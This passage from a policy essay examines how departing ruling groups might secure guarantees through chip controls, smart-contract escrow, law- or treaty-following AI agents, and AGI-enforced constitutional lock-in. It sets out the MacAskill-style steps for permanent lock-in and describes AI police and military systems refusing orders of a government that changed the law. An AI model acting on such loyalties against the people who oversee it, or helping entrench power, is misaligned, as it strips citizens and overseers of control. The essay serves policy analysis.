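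American legislation is heading towards something weaker. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify where advanced chips are. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In July it was likely to be added to the Senate's defence bill, according to Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026). CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that it forbids kill switches, but the clause quoted there says only that the bill does not require them. Even if all new chips had limits, governments and companies would still have older chips without them, and a state able to make its own chips could leave the limits out.

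### Payments from escrow

A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out an agreed action when certain conditions hold. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) contrasts it with a legal contract, which needs a third party such as a court to enforce it. A smart contract can hold money in escrow, so neither side can withdraw it alone.

Suppose trials of the old ruling group are worth 3 billion dollars to a new government. The government puts 5 billion in escrow, which it is supposed to forfeit if it arrests anyone on an agreed list. If an arrest has an 80 percent chance of triggering the forfeit, the expected loss is 4 billion, which is more than the trials are worth, so the government leaves the group alone. The escrow protects the group from prosecution, as the threat of a coup protected South American armies.

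The program cannot detect an arrest, so someone has to report it, and a panel of reporters can be bribed or threatened just as key-holders can. If the group receives the forfeited money, it may gain by provoking an arrest, so the money would have to go elsewhere. The payment would also punish a government for decisions that independent prosecutors and judges make, which would give it a reason to interfere with them.

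Smart contracts have handled large sums for about a decade, but the operators of the network they run on can override them if enough of them agree. In 2016 someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and took tens of millions of dollars. Within weeks most of the network's operators adopted new software that moved the money back. *Conditional Recall* (2025) raises a more general problem. A commitment has value only if the other side believes it, and outsiders may be unable to inspect all of the code, or someone may change it after they have looked. A state can also freeze or tax the money when its owners convert it into ordinary currency.

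### AI systems trained to keep an agreement

An AI system might apply an agreement to events that no programmer had foreseen. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars for "law-following AI", agents that refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit the people they work for. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call the technology only "plausibly desirable". *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that AI agents should be disposed to obey the law without the threat of punishment, which may not deter them because their motives may differ from people's and it may become impossible to switch them off.

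Law-following AI agents would protect a new government better than they would protect the former rulers. They should refuse an order from the old regime to occupy parliament. But if parliament repealed the former rulers' amnesty, the agents would presumably help to enforce the repeal.

*Treaty-Following AI* (2025), by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, comes closer to an exit guarantee. It proposes AI agents that would follow a state's instructions unless these breached a particular treaty. If a domestic pact replaced the treaty, police and military systems could refuse to arrest the former rulers or to restore them to power, even after parliament had changed the law.

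Developers already train models to follow written principles. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure other countries about its AI, notes that current methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour and that verifying claims about AI systems still raises unsolved technical problems. Verification matters because a restriction on an AI system reassures only people who know about it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), which models such restrictions as commitment devices, assumes that everyone can observe them.

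Interpreting the guarantee is a separate difficulty. Maas and Olasunkanmi want agents to stop and reason about whether an action is legal. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that this assumes a model can reflect on legal issues and reach a decision. Even a model that can might struggle with Brazil's amnesty, whose wording on "connected" crimes lawyers have disputed for decades. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having special courts or arbitrators settle such questions, but those people could then override the agents. Anyone able to retrain or replace the model could do the same, unless the parties also used split keys to control changes and secure hardware to prove which model was running.

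### What a device can protect

The table sets out, as an inference from these designs, what each could do for a departing group.

| What the group wants | What a device could do | How the state could still undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A pension | Pay it from escrow | Freeze or tax the money on conversion |
| A share of computing | License chips up to a cap | Cut the power or seize the building |
| Access to a model | Answer queries from sealed hardware | Shut the data centre |
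| Freedom from arrest | Make an arrest expensive | Pay the price, or let the courts act |
| A good reputation | Nothing | Open the archives |
| Protection from a changed law | Keep machines loyal to the old text | Use human police and judges |

The first three are easier because most of what the group wants is inside the device, whereas an arrest happens outside it. A device could reliably prevent arrests only if the police depended on machines built not to make them, and then whoever wrote the pact would control the police. Aarne and Petrie point out that if a country's military consists largely of AI, whoever controls those systems controls the country in practice. A guarantee strong enough to protect people from the state would therefore also be a reserved domain.

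### Guarantees that never end

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could keep institutions in place indefinitely. The philosopher William MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Past rulers died, could not fix their successors' values and could not build institutions that would reliably pursue their aims. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which could do roughly any mental work that people can, might remove those limits. A dominant power that wanted to preserve a constitution could proceed like this:

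- Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
- Let it run the country, or build all police and military systems to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes.
- Store copies of its weights in several places.
- Reload the original regularly to check that later versions, which change as they learn, have kept the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. He thinks two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify that the other's police and military systems were loyal to the treaty.

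The rulers could start with temporary control and extend it. MacAskill imagines a government that secures 10 years in power, uses them to secure 20 more, and then 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If each step is twice as long as the last and has a 90 percent chance of success, the government has a 59 percent chance of completing five steps, which cover 310 years. A government that faced the same 10 percent risk every decade would have only a 4 percent chance of lasting that long.

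All this depends on AI that does not exist and on reliable ways to give it goals and check them, which researchers also lack. MacAskill says such events are likely enough to matter, though he is not confident they will happen.

A self-enforcing guarantee, if it worked, would remove the process through which victims obtained justice in South America. Chile's amnesty failed because judges began to read the decree in ways the junta had never intended. An AGI loyal to the original meaning would have rejected the argument that disappearances were continuing crimes, and the chances of the families of the disappeared would not have improved with time. Many of those who would be harmed by such a guarantee have no part in negotiating it. Argentina's stolen children, for example, were infants or not yet born when the crimes took place.

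A ruler without a guarantee may stay in power and create more victims. This is a serious argument for some guarantee but a weak one for a permanent guarantee, because a ruler has little use for protection that outlasts him. The case for permanence would be stronger if technology greatly lengthened lives, which MacAskill thinks possible, or if the ruling group cared more about its ideology than its own safety. Permanence would not ensure good behaviour either, since Myanmar's army staged a coup even though no elected majority could remove its reserved seats.

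### Guarantees that can lapse

The same devices could make a guarantee temporary. If a licence expires unless the holders renew it, those who want to continue the protection have to act, whereas a constitutional veto lasts until its opponents manage to remove it. The first term could be long enough to cover the years the group fears most, with short renewals after that. The group's share of computing could also shrink on a fixed schedule, as Chile's copper levy will from 2029. Aarne and Petrie discuss a "ratchet" that would let rules on chips only become looser. An exit deal could use a ratchet in the opposite direction, so that the group's privileges could only shrink.

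Attaching conditions to the guarantees would give the new government something in return. The pension might continue only while the group disclosed its AI systems and inspectors found no hidden copies of the model weights. Inspectors can never prove that no copy exists, so the conditions would deter a breach but not rule it out.

Independent key-holders could judge whether the group had met the conditions. They would need to live in several countries and serve staggered terms, and neither side could have the power to replace them alone. Their mandate would also have to exclude amnesty for torture, killing and forced disappearance, because the Inter-American Court accepts no amnesty for these, whoever grants it.

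The most useful limit on these guarantees would be to have them protect people and property but not power. Former leaders could keep a home, a pension, money for lawyers and the same AI services that any customer can buy. They would give up the model weights, exclusive access to models, and any vote on the rules for the state's chips or weapons. A government could accept such terms for decades, because they would not limit what voters could decide.

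The government offered terms only because the group controlled the systems. Once the group gave up that control, only the escrow and the key-holders would protect it. A group confident in its systems would probably refuse, but it might accept if rival models were catching up or if it had begun to doubt that its systems would keep obeying it.
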